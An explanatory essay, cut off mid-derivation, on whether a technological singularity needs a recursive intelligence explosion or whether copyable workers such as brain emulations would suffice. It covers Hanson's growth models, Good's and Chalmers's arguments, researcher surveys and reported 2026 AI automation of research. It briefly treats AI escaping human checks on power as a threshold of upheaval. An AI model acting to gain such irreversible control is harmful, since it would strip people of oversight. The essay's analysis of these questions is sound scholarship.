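# Does the singularity need an intelligence explosion, or would brain emulation be enough?

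## The question to be judged and the terms it uses

Some scientists expect machine intelligence to transform the world only if each generation of machines designs a smarter one. Others, most prominently the economist Robin Hanson, expect that copying human brains into computers would transform the economy and society even if no copy became smarter than the person it came from.

In the broadest sense, a singularity is a point in history at which technology causes growth or events to depart from all earlier trends. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the word to 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technical change that seemed to be nearing some "essential singularity in the history of the race". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge took up the term in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized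 it in a 2005 bestseller.

By 2026 people were using "singularity" loosely. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects the year's declarations. Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, told their investors that the world had entered the singularity on January 1st. They had commercial evidence in mind, as new sign-ups to Stripe rose 50% in a year and the number of firms incorporating through its service more than doubled. Elon Musk said in January that the singularity had begun, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed in July. Jack Clark, a cofounder of the AI company Anthropic, used the word to mean a drastic speed-up of science and technology as a whole, in an October lecture to the International Monetary Fund that *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) reprints. A boom in new companies could happen without such a speed-up, or the other way round.

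### Three schools and three answers

In an essay on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the uses of the word "singularity" into three schools.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technology feeds on itself and so keeps speeding up. In the strong form of this view, progress follows smooth exponential curves, from which a forecaster can predict when a given machine will arrive. Vinge's "event horizon" school starts from the fact that human brains have produced all progress so far. It holds that once something smarter takes over, people can no longer foresee what happens, just as nobody can predict a chess champion's moves without playing at the champion's level. The intelligence-explosion school, which goes back to the statistician I. J. Good and includes Yudkowsky, holds that smarter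 minds design still smarter minds, which do the same in turn.

Mild versions of these ideas are compatible, but the strong versions contradict each other. A forecaster who extends today's trend in computer chips to describe the year 2099 has to deny both that smarter minds would make the future unpredictable and that such minds would change the trend once they did the research.

Whether the singularity needs an intelligence explosion depends on what "singularity" means. For the accelerating-change school it does not, since anything that steepens the curve will do, and cheap copies of skilled workers might steepen it a great deal. On Vinge's usage it needs minds smarter than human ones, though they need not go on to improve themselves without limit. On Good's usage, which Chalmers adopts as the "core sense" of the word, the explosion is the singularity, so the answer is yes by definition.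 Hanson can therefore say that no explosion is needed, and Chalmers that one is, even if they disagree only about what the word means. The question worth arguing about is whether the world would change as much without an explosion as with one.

Chalmers also describes a very strict sense of "singularity", borrowed from mathematics, in which some quantity goes to infinity. The standard illustration comes from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of work by chip designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on the chips. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … comes to 4, so infinitely many doublings occur within four years in the model. This is singular growth, meaning growth that becomes infinite at a finite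 date in a model. As Chalmers grants, physics rules out the infinity, and such a process could at most reach the physical limits quickly.

The designers in that example think faster, but no mind becomes smarter, so Chalmers calls it a speed explosion and distinguishes it from an intelligence explosion. The distinction matters for emulated brains because a faster chip would give a copied person more thinking time per day without making that person smarter.

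### Good's argument

Good published the argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", those machines could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make".

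The premise that a machine can design a better one doesn't establish how much better the new machine would be or how long the improvement would take. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't quite follow from it, though Good thought it "unquestionably" would. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats the size and speed of improvements as the central open problem and compares the process to a nuclear pile, where the outcome depends on how many new neutrons each neutron releases. The process runs away if each improvement in intelligence leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size, and fizzles if it leads to fewer than one.

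Self-improvement, a milder process than an intelligence explosion, is the use of AI or emulated minds to build better AI, whether or not this leads to runaway gains. It is already happening. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. They define an intelligence explosion by its pace, as AI progress that packs years of advances into months or less. Good's idea also requires that progress to reach intelligence far beyond the human level. In what follows, an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise to that level of intelligence that happens because each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Chalmers defines "far beyond" as at least as far above the most intelligent human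 as that human is above a mouse.

No intelligence explosion had started by September 2026, even by the pace definition. Chan and colleagues wrote then that the productivity gains from automating AI research were still too small to start one, though newer systems were probably getting close. So the development that Musk and Altman saw arriving that year was not Good's singularity.

### Brain emulation and copyable workers

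A brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave, learn and remember as that brain would. It is also called uploading or brain digitisation.

To emulate a brain, technicians would first scan it finely enough to trace every neuron and the connections between them. The resulting map, called a connectome, is only a wiring diagram, so modellers would have to add rules for how each kind of cell fires. They would also need rules for how its connections strengthen or weaken with experience, or the copy could not learn. A computer would then run the model and feed it signals from a robot body or a simulated one.

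Brain emulation is attractive because it doesn't require a theory of intelligence. In a 2012 reply to critics, also titled *The Singularity*, Chalmers pointed out that researchers could copy a brain by brute force first and understand it later by experimenting on the emulation. He asks only that the copy have enough internal detail to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour.

Some philosophers and scientists think that even this cannot be achieved. The physicist Roger Penrose has argued that no computation can reproduce human thought. Chalmers answers that Penrose still regards the brain as a mechanism, so engineers could in principle build a machine that exploits the same physical processes. John Searle objects instead that an emulation might do everything a person does and still have no mind. His objection does not affect the economic question, because an emulated accountant who produces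 correct accounts has done an accountant's work, with or without an inner life. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of the argument.

An emulation is economically unusual because it is a file. Clark began the IMF lecture by noting that there is only one Clark, with almost 40 years of experience behind the speech. An emulation of Clark would need those 40 years only once, and then anyone with the file and enough hardware could run ten thousand copies. A copyable worker is any machine, whether an emulated brain or an AI, that does human work and that its owner can duplicate for the price of the hardware. Today's AI systems already fit this definition for the work they can do, so evidence about them bears on Hanson's economics even if nobody ever scans a human brain.

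Claims about such workers are usually stated as doubling times. A quantity's doubling time is how long it takes to double at its present growth rate. An economy that grows 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one that grows 30% a year doubles in about 2.6 years. Over eighteen years, the slower economy becomes 1.7 times as large and the faster one more than a hundred times as large.

### Three claims inside the question

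"Does the singularity need an intelligence explosion, or would brain emulation be enough?" runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

1. Necessity: without an intelligence explosion there will be no upheaval.
2. Sufficiency: brain emulation alone, with no mind smarter than a person, would bring an upheaval.
3. Separation: a world with brain emulations would stay free of an intelligence explosion.

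If emulation would be enough to cause the upheaval, an intelligence explosion isn't necessary. But an explosion could be unnecessary even if emulation isn't enough, because ordinary AI systems could do the work of copyable workers while emulation stays too expensive or comes too late to matter. In that case, Hanson would be right about the economics of copyable workers but wrong about which technology provides them.

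Separation is the easiest of the claims to overlook. Emulated engineers could work on faster chips, better emulation software and AI. If a company ran a thousand copies of its best AI researcher at ten times human speed, and within a few years they built something much smarter than themselves, emulation would have been "enough" only in the sense that it started an intelligence explosion. Sufficiency could still be true of what copying would have done on its own, but nobody would be able to observe that outcome.

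### Four tests of what matters

"Upheaval" is still vague. Four tests make it checkable, and each needs a threshold, because small changes on any of them are historically normal.

**Growth of output.** The threshold is explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by at least 30% a year, about ten times the recent rate. This growth should last for at least one doubling, so that a rebound after a slump does not count. Any such threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but this one is high enough to exclude most of what people now call a singularity. 新智元's *Anthropic宣布奇点已至！SI或把美国GDP推上44万亿美元* (2026), a Chinese press report on Clark's lecture, gives projections from Anthropic's economists. With no extra boost from AI, US output in 2030 would be $33.5 trillion. In their extreme scenario, which assumes that AI takes over complex research and improves itself, output would be 32.4% higher, at about $44.4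 trillion. Spread evenly over the five years from 2025, that is growth of roughly 8% a year, compared with 2% in the baseline, and is still far below the 30% threshold.

**Wages and who earns income.** The threshold here is that most people can no longer live on what their work earns and depend instead on what they own or what others give them. A steep rise in wages would not meet it, because the same people would still be earning in the same way. Survey evidence suggests that "full automation" is a poor stand-in for this test. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked some AI researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when machines would be able to do so for every *occupation*. Although the two questions sound nearly identical, the forecasts gave even odds by 2047 for tasks and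 by 2116 for occupations. Both questions also concerned what machines could do, not whether employers would adopt them, and wages depend on adoption.

**Scientific capability.** The threshold is technological progress more than ten times as fast as before, or a decade of advances in under a year. Grace and colleagues use this figure in their question about an intelligence explosion. The speedup has to include fields that depend on laboratories, such as batteries and vaccines. Mathematics, which needs no laboratories, may have passed the threshold already. Kahn reports that in October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers that addressed more than 370 open problems. But Chan and colleagues allow that even AI systems superhuman in every field might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have to give approval.

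**Who controls the future.** The threshold is the point at which some company, government or population of machines can make decisions that everybody else, acting together, cannot reverse. It can't be defined by a number. Chan and colleagues observe that the existing checks on power work only as long as nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. This is the hardest test to judge from outside, because the threshold could be crossed quietly in a year when the growth figures looked normal.

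This report uses four tests mainly because emulation could pass some and fail others. It might be enough for explosive growth and still leave human institutions in charge, or it might ruin wages while slow experiments limit the pace of science.

### Who holds what

Hanson affirms sufficiency and forecasts an emulation economy with a doubling time between a month and a year. Chalmers argues that superintelligence will arrive within centuries unless disaster, disinclination or deliberate prevention stops it. Chalmers's main argument that machines can reach human level relies on emulation, which conflicts with separation. Yudkowsky insists that the explosion thesis is distinct from a general economic speed-up, and notes that Hanson's model, despite its short doubling times, contains no agent smarter than an existing human. Some sceptics doubt both routes, such as the cultural theorist Arkady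 Plotnitsky, who rejected the explosion and suggested that the brain may be too complex to emulate any time soon. Others, such as the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, doubt only the explosion.

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 articles by philosophers, AI researchers and others in response to Chalmers's 2010 paper. In a 2012 reply, Chalmers roughly sorted them by their attitude to the claim that a singularity is likely. About four endorsed it, another eleven or so leaned towards it or were sympathetic, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven rejected it. One article, on consciousness, was left out of the count. The contributors had chosen to write about the subject, and Chalmers was classifying responses to his own work, so the count describes only that 2012 exchange. Hanson is listed among the mild sceptics despite expecting the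 world economy to double within months, because the count was about Good's singularity.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea of AI recursively improving itself. But 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive growth, mostly on technical grounds such as limits on computing power, and academics were more doubtful than people at the leading AI companies. Interviewees at the companies attributed this difference to having watched progress from the inside, while more sceptical interviewees pointed out that companies with investors to please have reasons to exaggerate. Both explanations are plausible, and we can't tell which is right from a sample of 25 that was partly recruited through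 personal contacts.

The survey by Grace and colleagues is much larger, with 2,778 participants who had published at leading AI venues. It described the argument that AI doing nearly all research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years, and asked how likely the argument was to be broadly correct. The median answer was "even chance". But the participants answered in October 2023, and AI has since taken over much of the work in question. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, by August 2026 AI was doing 26% of the company's research and development while people gave it only broad supervision, up from 1% in March.

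Two further questions were about what would happen after machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster two years later, and an 80% chance for thirty years later. For machines vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. The higher figures for the speed-up are only suggestive, since respondents were not asked what would cause it, but the world Hanson describes is roughly one with the speed-up and without the vastly superhuman machines.

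## Calculating growth when workers can be copied but do not get smarter

Hanson's case for an upheaval without an intelligence explosion starts from the fact that about two thirds of all income in rich countries goes directly to wages. He argued in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008) that even a spectacular improvement to one part of the economy does little for the whole, because the other parts stay the same. Radical nanotechnology, for instance, would only cut the capital costs of manufacturing, which he put at under 10% of US output. To change the growth rate, an invention would have to replace or greatly improve human labour, which is used to make almost everything in the economy.

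### The flooded plateau

Hanson pictures all the tasks in the economy as a landscape. The ground is higher where people are better at a task compared with machines, so gourmet cooking and elite hairdressing are in the hills. Machines are the sea, which rises and covers more land as they get cheaper or more capable.

When machines take over some tasks, the tasks left to people become more valuable. When machines took over most of car assembly in the 1920s, car designers and machinists earned more because much more money depended on their work, while saddle makers and stable hands earned less. So far the gains have outweighed the losses, and centuries of better machines have not set off explosive growth.

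A wide plateau would change that, because a small further rise would flood a huge number of tasks at once. Hanson expected one if the cheapest smart machines were brain emulations, since a copied person would be good and bad at roughly the same things as other people. His earlier, more technical paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, gives a numerical example. Suppose people's advantage over machines is only three times as large in the job at the 75th percentile as in the job at the 25th. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year, machines go from doing a quarter of all job types to doing three quarters in four years.

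In the IEEE Spectrum article Hanson gives three reasons why growth would speed up after the flood:

1. Firms could make workers much faster than people can raise and educate children.
2. Computing has long become cheaper faster than the economy has grown, and the cost of a workforce made of computers would fall at that faster rate.
3. A faster-growing economy would use and develop more computers, and wider use brings faster innovation.

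He stresses that the forecast doesn't depend on how quickly machines reach human ability or how quickly their intelligence rises. Machines that do most important mental tasks as well as people do would be enough.

Hanson was less confident than the printed article suggests. It opens with him expecting a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and quoted his last draft, in which a break "may" come and would be "just as dramatic" as those two.

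### How much of the speed-up comes from copying

Hanson thought that making workers quickly could "easily double or quadruple growth rates". A world economy growing 3% a year would then grow 6% to 12% a year. Reaching the 30% that counts as explosive growth would also require cheaper hardware.

The formal model in the Hanson paper on machine intelligence allows us to separate the two. Output depends on labour, ordinary computers and all other capital, and each has a weight for how strongly output responds to it: 0.25 for labour, 0.02 for computers and 0.5 for the rest. The human population grows 1.5% a year, general technology improves 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. While machines are too expensive to compete for human jobs, the economy grows 4.3% a year and doubles every 16 years. Once they are cheap enough, labour's weight moves over to computers, whose weight rises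 to 0.27. Yearly growth is then

(1% + 0.27 × 34.7%) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45%

and output doubles every 18 months. (The 34.7% is the continuous yearly rate of a price that halves every two years.)

If machines can do every human job but hardware stops getting cheaper, the second term in the first bracket vanishes and long-run growth is 1% ÷ 0.23, or about 4.3%, the same rate as at the start. In this model, copying workers matters mainly because it makes the whole economy's growth depend on how fast computers get cheaper. Growth passes 30% only if the price of computers halves at least every three years or so.

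No machine in the model becomes smarter than a person. The machines do not speed up hardware progress either, because Hanson assumes that hardware prices keep falling at their old pace, which he regarded as conservative. In a variant where technology improves with production experience, lowering labour's share from 0.25 to 0.24 and giving the difference to machines ends steady growth, and growth then keeps accelerating. A result that sensitive isn't much use as a forecast, but it explains why Hanson thought 45% was on the low side.

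The weights in the main model sum to only 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70%. Hanson chose these weights to prevent runaway growth. He notes that growth theorists often assume that doubling all inputs at least doubles output. Under that assumption, copying workers can be enough on its own to produce runaway growth.

### The calculation with constant returns

The standard formula for output is

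Y = A K^a L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, so twice the capital with twice the labour gives twice the output. Let a be 1/3. If the number of workers is fixed, added capital has falling returns: it takes eight times as much capital to double output, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Sooner or later investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops unless technology improves.

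Now let a worker cost c units of capital, like any other machine. Owners can put capital into equipment or into workers, and they get the most output if a share a goes into equipment and the other 1 − a into workers. There is then aK of equipment and there are (1 − a)K/c workers, leaving out the humans, who soon make up a tiny part of the workforce. The formula becomes

Y = A (aK)^a ((1 − a)K/c)^(1−a) = BK

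with B = A a^a (1 − a)^(1−a) / c^(1−a).

Output is now proportional to capital, so capital no longer has diminishing returns. B is the yearly output from one unit of capital. It varies as c^−(1−a), so it rises as workers get cheaper. If the economy saves a share s of its output and a share d of its capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at the rate sB − d, even though technology, A, stays the same. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* summarizes this loop as "more capital → more output → more capital".

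The made-up inputs B = 0.3, s = 0.3 and d = 0.05 give an ordinary starting growth rate of 0.3 × 0.3 − 0.05, or 4% a year. If the cost of a worker then falls a hundredfold, B rises by a factor of 100^(2/3), or about 21.5, to roughly 6.5, and growth rises to 189% a year.

| Fall in the cost of a worker | B | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 4% | 17 years |
| 10-fold | 1.4 | 37% | 23 months |
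| 100-fold | 6.5 | 189% | 4.4 months |
| 1,000-fold | 30 | 895% | 4 weeks |

A roughly eightfold fall is enough to reach 30% growth. The rates in the table are continuous, so they are smaller than the equivalent percentage change over a year. At 189%, the economy is 6.6 times as large after twelve months.

In the model, a single fall in the cost of workers raises the growth rate, rather than just lifting output once. Growth then stays at the higher rate for as long as owners can keep adding both workers and equipment.

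The model also assumes that new capital becomes productive immediately. When B is 6.5, capital produces output equal to its own value in eight weeks, so a delay of months slows growth considerably. If new capital takes a year on average to come into use, growth in the hundredfold case drops from 189% to about 95%. That is still explosive, with the economy doubling in about nine months.

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) doubted that any single invention could set off growth like this. He argued that a technology would have to raise the return on the worst investment anyone still makes, which means improving almost every form of capital. He thought the world economy needed a long time to absorb even a technology as broadly useful as the computer, but that all new technologies together might bring very fast growth by about 2150. Finney (2004) reposted a later Hanson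 essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, to a mailing list and asked how Hanson reconciled his earlier doubts with his forecast of such a jump from uploads.

In the formula, cheap workers raise B, the yield on capital in general, because nearly every investment project needs labour. Cheap electricity, which Hanson used in 1998 as an example of an improvement that hardly matters, would not do this. So copyable workers come close to meeting his condition. But firms could take a long time to reorganise around them even if the return on hiring them is high, so Hanson's concern about slow absorption still applies.

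### If returns diminish after all

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that the growth predicted by Y = BK depends on the exponent on capital being exactly 1. If it is even slightly lower, diminishing returns set in again and growth eventually slows to an ordinary pace.

This is correct about the long run, but a very large change could come first. If the exponent in the hundredfold case is lowered from 1 to 0.95, output is still growing at roughly 125% a year after capital has grown a thousandfold. Even with an exponent of 0.77, the sum of the weights in Hanson's model, growth stays above 30% a year until capital has multiplied about six hundred times and output more than a hundred times. Hanson's model has no such burst of growth because its machines enter the workforce gradually, starting when they cost as much as the people they replace. A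 sudden large fall in the cost of a worker would cause one even if long-run growth hardly changed.

The exponent could also be above 1. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, point out that some of the added workers would do research, and that any number of people can use the same idea. More workers, even if they were no smarter, would therefore improve technology as well as add to output. New ideas get harder to find, but if this happens at the rate economists have estimated for the United States, growth would still be super-exponential as long as the exponent on capital exceeded about 0.68.

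The two researchers, who worked at the research group Epoch AI, also ran the constant-technology version with actual prices. They calculated that output would grow at least 30% a year if a machine worker cost at most $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. With 2023 hardware prices and a middling estimate of how much computation a brain does, such a worker cost about $15,000. An economy that saved a fifth of its output, as Western countries have done, would then reach 30% growth. If the brain does ten times as much computation, as higher estimates have it, the economy would have to save everything it produced. The calculation leaves out robot bodies and any rise in chip prices from the extra demand.

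Doubling the number of people and machines might double output only because twice as many people are consuming the same things. If statisticians don't count what machine workers consume, explosive growth requires each human to consume far more every year, and without new inventions people might run out of things worth having more of. Erdil and Besiroglu discuss this objection and accept part of it. They think it makes explosive growth much harder if AI cannot speed up research. But they note that just raising everyone to the living standard of the richest people would multiply output many times over without new technology.

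In 2023 they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

### What the growth eras can support

These models can give almost any growth rate with the right inputs, and Hanson also looked to history. In the IEEE Spectrum article, he divides the human past into three eras of steady growth. Foragers multiplied from about 10,000 to 4 million over two million years, doubling roughly every 250,000 years. The farming economy doubled every 900 years, and the industrial economy doubles every 15. The change to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the change to industry about 60 times. He writes that another jump of the same kind would make the economy double in "somewhere from a week to a month".

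That isn't what the numbers give. Fifteen years divided by 60 is three months, and fifteen years divided by 250 is about three weeks.

The mismatch probably comes from the research behind the article. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted two models to 54 estimates of world output. In the model he preferred, eras blend into each other, and the industrial era is still arriving. Once it had fully arrived, output would double every 6.3 years, growing about 11% a year. Dividing 6.3 years by 60 and by 250 gives about five and a half weeks and nine days, close to the printed range. If that is where the range came from, it is based on a growth rate that the world economy has never reached.

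Hanson's other model adds up four separate exponential curves. It gives a next doubling time of between about two and a half weeks and four years, depending on which earlier jump the next one resembles. The two models fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%, so the fit gives little basis for choosing between them. Hanson also checked what each model would have predicted from data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the following century. The four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth, and the model he preferred predicted only 22-fold.

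Hanson's forecasts varied accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), he gave a doubling time "between one month and four years". By 2000 his preferred model gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and the essay that Finney reposted in 2004 gave 7 to 16 days. The two-million-year historical record changed little between these forecasts, so most of the variation came from modelling choices. In the abstract of a later version of *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, he claims only that history "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days.

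Two past jumps are also very few to extrapolate from. Even if the next jump is drawn at random from the same distribution as those two, each of the three is equally likely to be the middle one, so the chance that the next falls between 60-fold and 250-fold is only one in three. Hanson sometimes adds an older jump, from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations. This raises the chance of landing between the smallest and largest past jumps to one in two, if we accept that brain size and economic output belong in the same series.

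Hanson cited a median projection that around 2025 the economy would start doubling every one to two years. This hadn't happened by late 2026, but that doesn't refute the model, because a median leaves even odds of a later date. Other versions of the same reasoning gave dates in the 2060s and 2070s.

### One long acceleration instead of separate eras

The economist Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) treats the same history as one accelerating process rather than a series of eras. It assumes that each person has the same small chance of inventing something and that everybody can use an invention once it exists, so technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people. It also assumes that for most of history better technology led to more people rather than richer ones, because population grew until food ran short again. Together, these assumptions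 imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. If that continued, population would become infinite at a finite date, which is singular growth.

The theory fits the long-run population figures surprisingly well. In Kremer's table, world population was 4 million in 10,000 BC and growing by 0.0045% a year. By 1960 it was 3 billion and growing by 2% a year, so population had increased about 750-fold and its growth rate about 450-fold. Kremer also compared regions that had no contact with each other for thousands of years, and found that technology progressed faster in those that started with more people, as the theory predicts.

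The pattern broke down after 1960, when population growth levelled off and then slowed. Curves of this kind also have a poor record as forecasts. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth becomes infinite between 1700 and 2000 in models extended from the first five centuries AD, and in the late twentieth century in models extended from the years 1300 to 1950. Hanson's best curve of this type reached infinity in 2004 and missed the data by 10% on average. His own models fit the data much better, but they also have more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier.

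Better data might decide between Hanson and Kremer, but the ancient data are partly guesswork, and the datasets are less independent than they look. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) explains that Angus Maddison's widely used history of world output draws heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's 1978 population atlas for everything before 1500. Most of Kremer's early population figures come from the same atlas, and Brad De Long's series, which Hanson used, starts from Kremer's figures. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a region's population from how advanced they believed its economy was, so their numbers are poor evidence about economic growth.

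Whether population growth seems to have accelerated before farming depends partly on the source. Kremer used older estimates by Edward Deevey, in which population grew about seven times as fast in the last 15,000 years before farming as in the 275,000 years before that. This looks like gradual acceleration. Hanson dismissed Deevey's numbers as forty-year-old speculation and replaced them with two estimates that imply steady growth. One came from anthropologists who used genetic evidence and could not reject steady exponential growth, which is a weaker conclusion than finding that growth was steady.

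In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson admitted that data on the early eras is "pretty poor" but found reassurance in excavations suggesting that farming villages had developed gradually. But gradual development fits Kremer's theory at least as well, and it fits badly with Hanson's preferred model, in which the change to farming was much sharper than the change to industry.

History does support the weaker claim that a century of steady growth doesn't guarantee another. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, nobody seems to dispute that the modern era has been far shorter than earlier ones and has grown far faster, whatever the reason. This somewhat weakens the objection that growth of 30% a year is absurd because it has never happened, but it doesn't support a doubling time of weeks or any other particular figure.

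Kremer's theory also suggests why copying workers could speed up growth. In *The Duplicator*, Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI and the long-term future, imagines a machine that makes instant adult copies of people. He describes an old loop in which more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. The loop broke when richer parents began to have fewer children, so extra output made people richer without adding many inventors. A duplicator would close the loop again because its owners could turn output directly into more inventors. Karnofsky thinks the economy might then double every year or even every month, although none of the copies would be smarter than the original.

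So the case for fast growth from copying holds whichever reading of history is right, and only the forecast of a new steady doubling time depends on Hanson's reading.

### Any copyable worker will do

The derivation of Y = BK does not assume that workers are brain emulations. The formula includes the cost of a worker, c, and growth is the same whether that money pays for an emulated accountant or an AI system that does accounts. Hanson's model also treats uploads and other machine intelligence as the same input.

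Whether most jobs open to machines at about the same price depends on the kind of machine. They would for emulations, which would have a person's mix of abilities. AI systems have a different mix, writing software well but still doing much physical work poorly, so they become competitive in different jobs at different times. Growth would then probably rise in stages, held back at each stage by tasks that machines cannot yet do. Brain emulation would therefore make Hanson's transition more sudden, but it isn't necessary for the transition to happen.

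This also means that people can accept Hanson's economics without expecting either emulation or an intelligence explosion, and Erdil and Besiroglu do. According to the description of *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, their interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, they reject an intelligence explosion as implausible but expect the economy to double every year or two.

### Ordinary jobs or research?

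In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by Epoch AI in 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett use this position to argue against the leaders of AI companies, who tend to describe the benefits of AI mainly as faster science. They estimate that research and development produced only about 20% of the growth in US labour productivity since 1988. About half came from giving workers more capital, and much of the rest from better management, practice and the spread of existing know-how. The United States also spends about twenty times as much on labour in general as on research labour. They argue that if machines can do both research and ordinary jobs, most of the economic value will come from automating ordinary jobs.

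They add that research is harder to automate than it looks. They judged that only 6 of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job could be done by abstract reasoning alone. The others involved physical work such as handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and running equipment. A machine able to do all 14 could already do most other people's jobs. They therefore expect a "general automation explosion", in which growth comes from the number and variety of machine workers.

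The growth accounting is weaker evidence than it looks. With a fixed number of workers, each addition of capital raises output by less, as the calculation with a = 1/3 showed. Firms keep investing largely because technology keeps improving. Some of the growth that Erdil and Barnett credit to capital would therefore have stopped without new technology, although not all new technology comes from formal research. We also can't infer what a thousand times as many researchers would add from a share measured when researchers were scarce.

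The best reply, *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D*, mostly accepts the economics but disputes the order of events. AI researchers earn very high salaries, so they are worth replacing even while machine workers are expensive. Their work also tolerates mistakes, since a few excellent ideas can make up for many bad ones, whereas a surgeon has to be reliable every time. Few regulations require humans to do AI research, and the companies that build AI know this job better than any other and have years of records to train on. The reply adds that Erdil and Barnett consider only AI improving its own software and leave out AI designing better chips, which could also speed up progress.

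Events since then favour the reply on which work gets automated first. AI took over most of the coding at Anthropic, while nothing comparable happened in nursing or retail work. But writing code is only part of AI research, and people were still closely involved in most of the company's research in August 2026. The order also doesn't settle where most of the growth will come from, because a company can automate its own researchers first and still earn most of its money later from machines that do everybody else's work.

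The reply also argues that the sector that adds most to output might not matter most. Governments competing for power would want automated research in AI, chip design and weapons before cheaper services, even if the services added more to national income. Erdil and Barnett could therefore be right that ordinary copyable workers are enough to meet the growth test, even if a much smaller number of automated researchers determined who controls the future.

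## Calculating what self-improvement adds

In the calculations for copied workers, machines got cheaper for reasons outside the model. With self-improvement, the machines do the research that makes the next machines cheaper or better. How much this adds depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, and on how long each round of research takes.

### The growth equation

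Let A be the capability of AI systems on some scale. Economists usually model the feedback as

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the initial speed, and r determines how strongly the speed responds to A, since doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^r.

If r is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is exactly 1, that rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If r is above 1, the rate rises with A and growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date in the equation.

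If k = 0.5 a year and A = 1 at the start, A grows at 50% a year at first, whatever r is. The solutions are (1 + 0.1t)^5 for r = 0.8, e^(0.5t) for r = 1, and 1/(1 − 0.1t)^5 for r = 1.2, where t is the number of years.

| Year | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 7.6 | 12 | 32 |
| 9 | 25 | 90 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 32 | 148 | infinite |

After two years the three cases are still so close that a forecaster with slightly noisy data could not tell them apart. Capability can grow a lot even when r is below 1. With r = 0.8, the growth rate halves over the decade, from 50% to 25% a year, but the systems end up 32 times as capable.

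### Where r comes from

The standard equation for research comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995:

dA/dt = q × L^*l* × A^(1−*b*)

Here L is the amount of research labour and q is a constant for how productive that labour is. The exponent *l* allows for duplicated effort. If *l* is 0.5, twice as many researchers produce only 41% more progress, because some of them do the same work or get in each other's way. The exponent *b* allows for ideas getting harder to find. If *b* is 0.3, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate a fixed team can achieve by 19%.

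With a fixed team, growth therefore always slows down. Jones explained the steady growth of the past by the growing number of researchers. AI could provide them in another way, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out. Suppose AI can do research as well as people can, and let A be its efficiency, meaning how much research labour it gets out of a given amount of computing. Total labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power devoted to research. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

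dA/dt = q × C^*l* × A^(1 + *l* − *b*)

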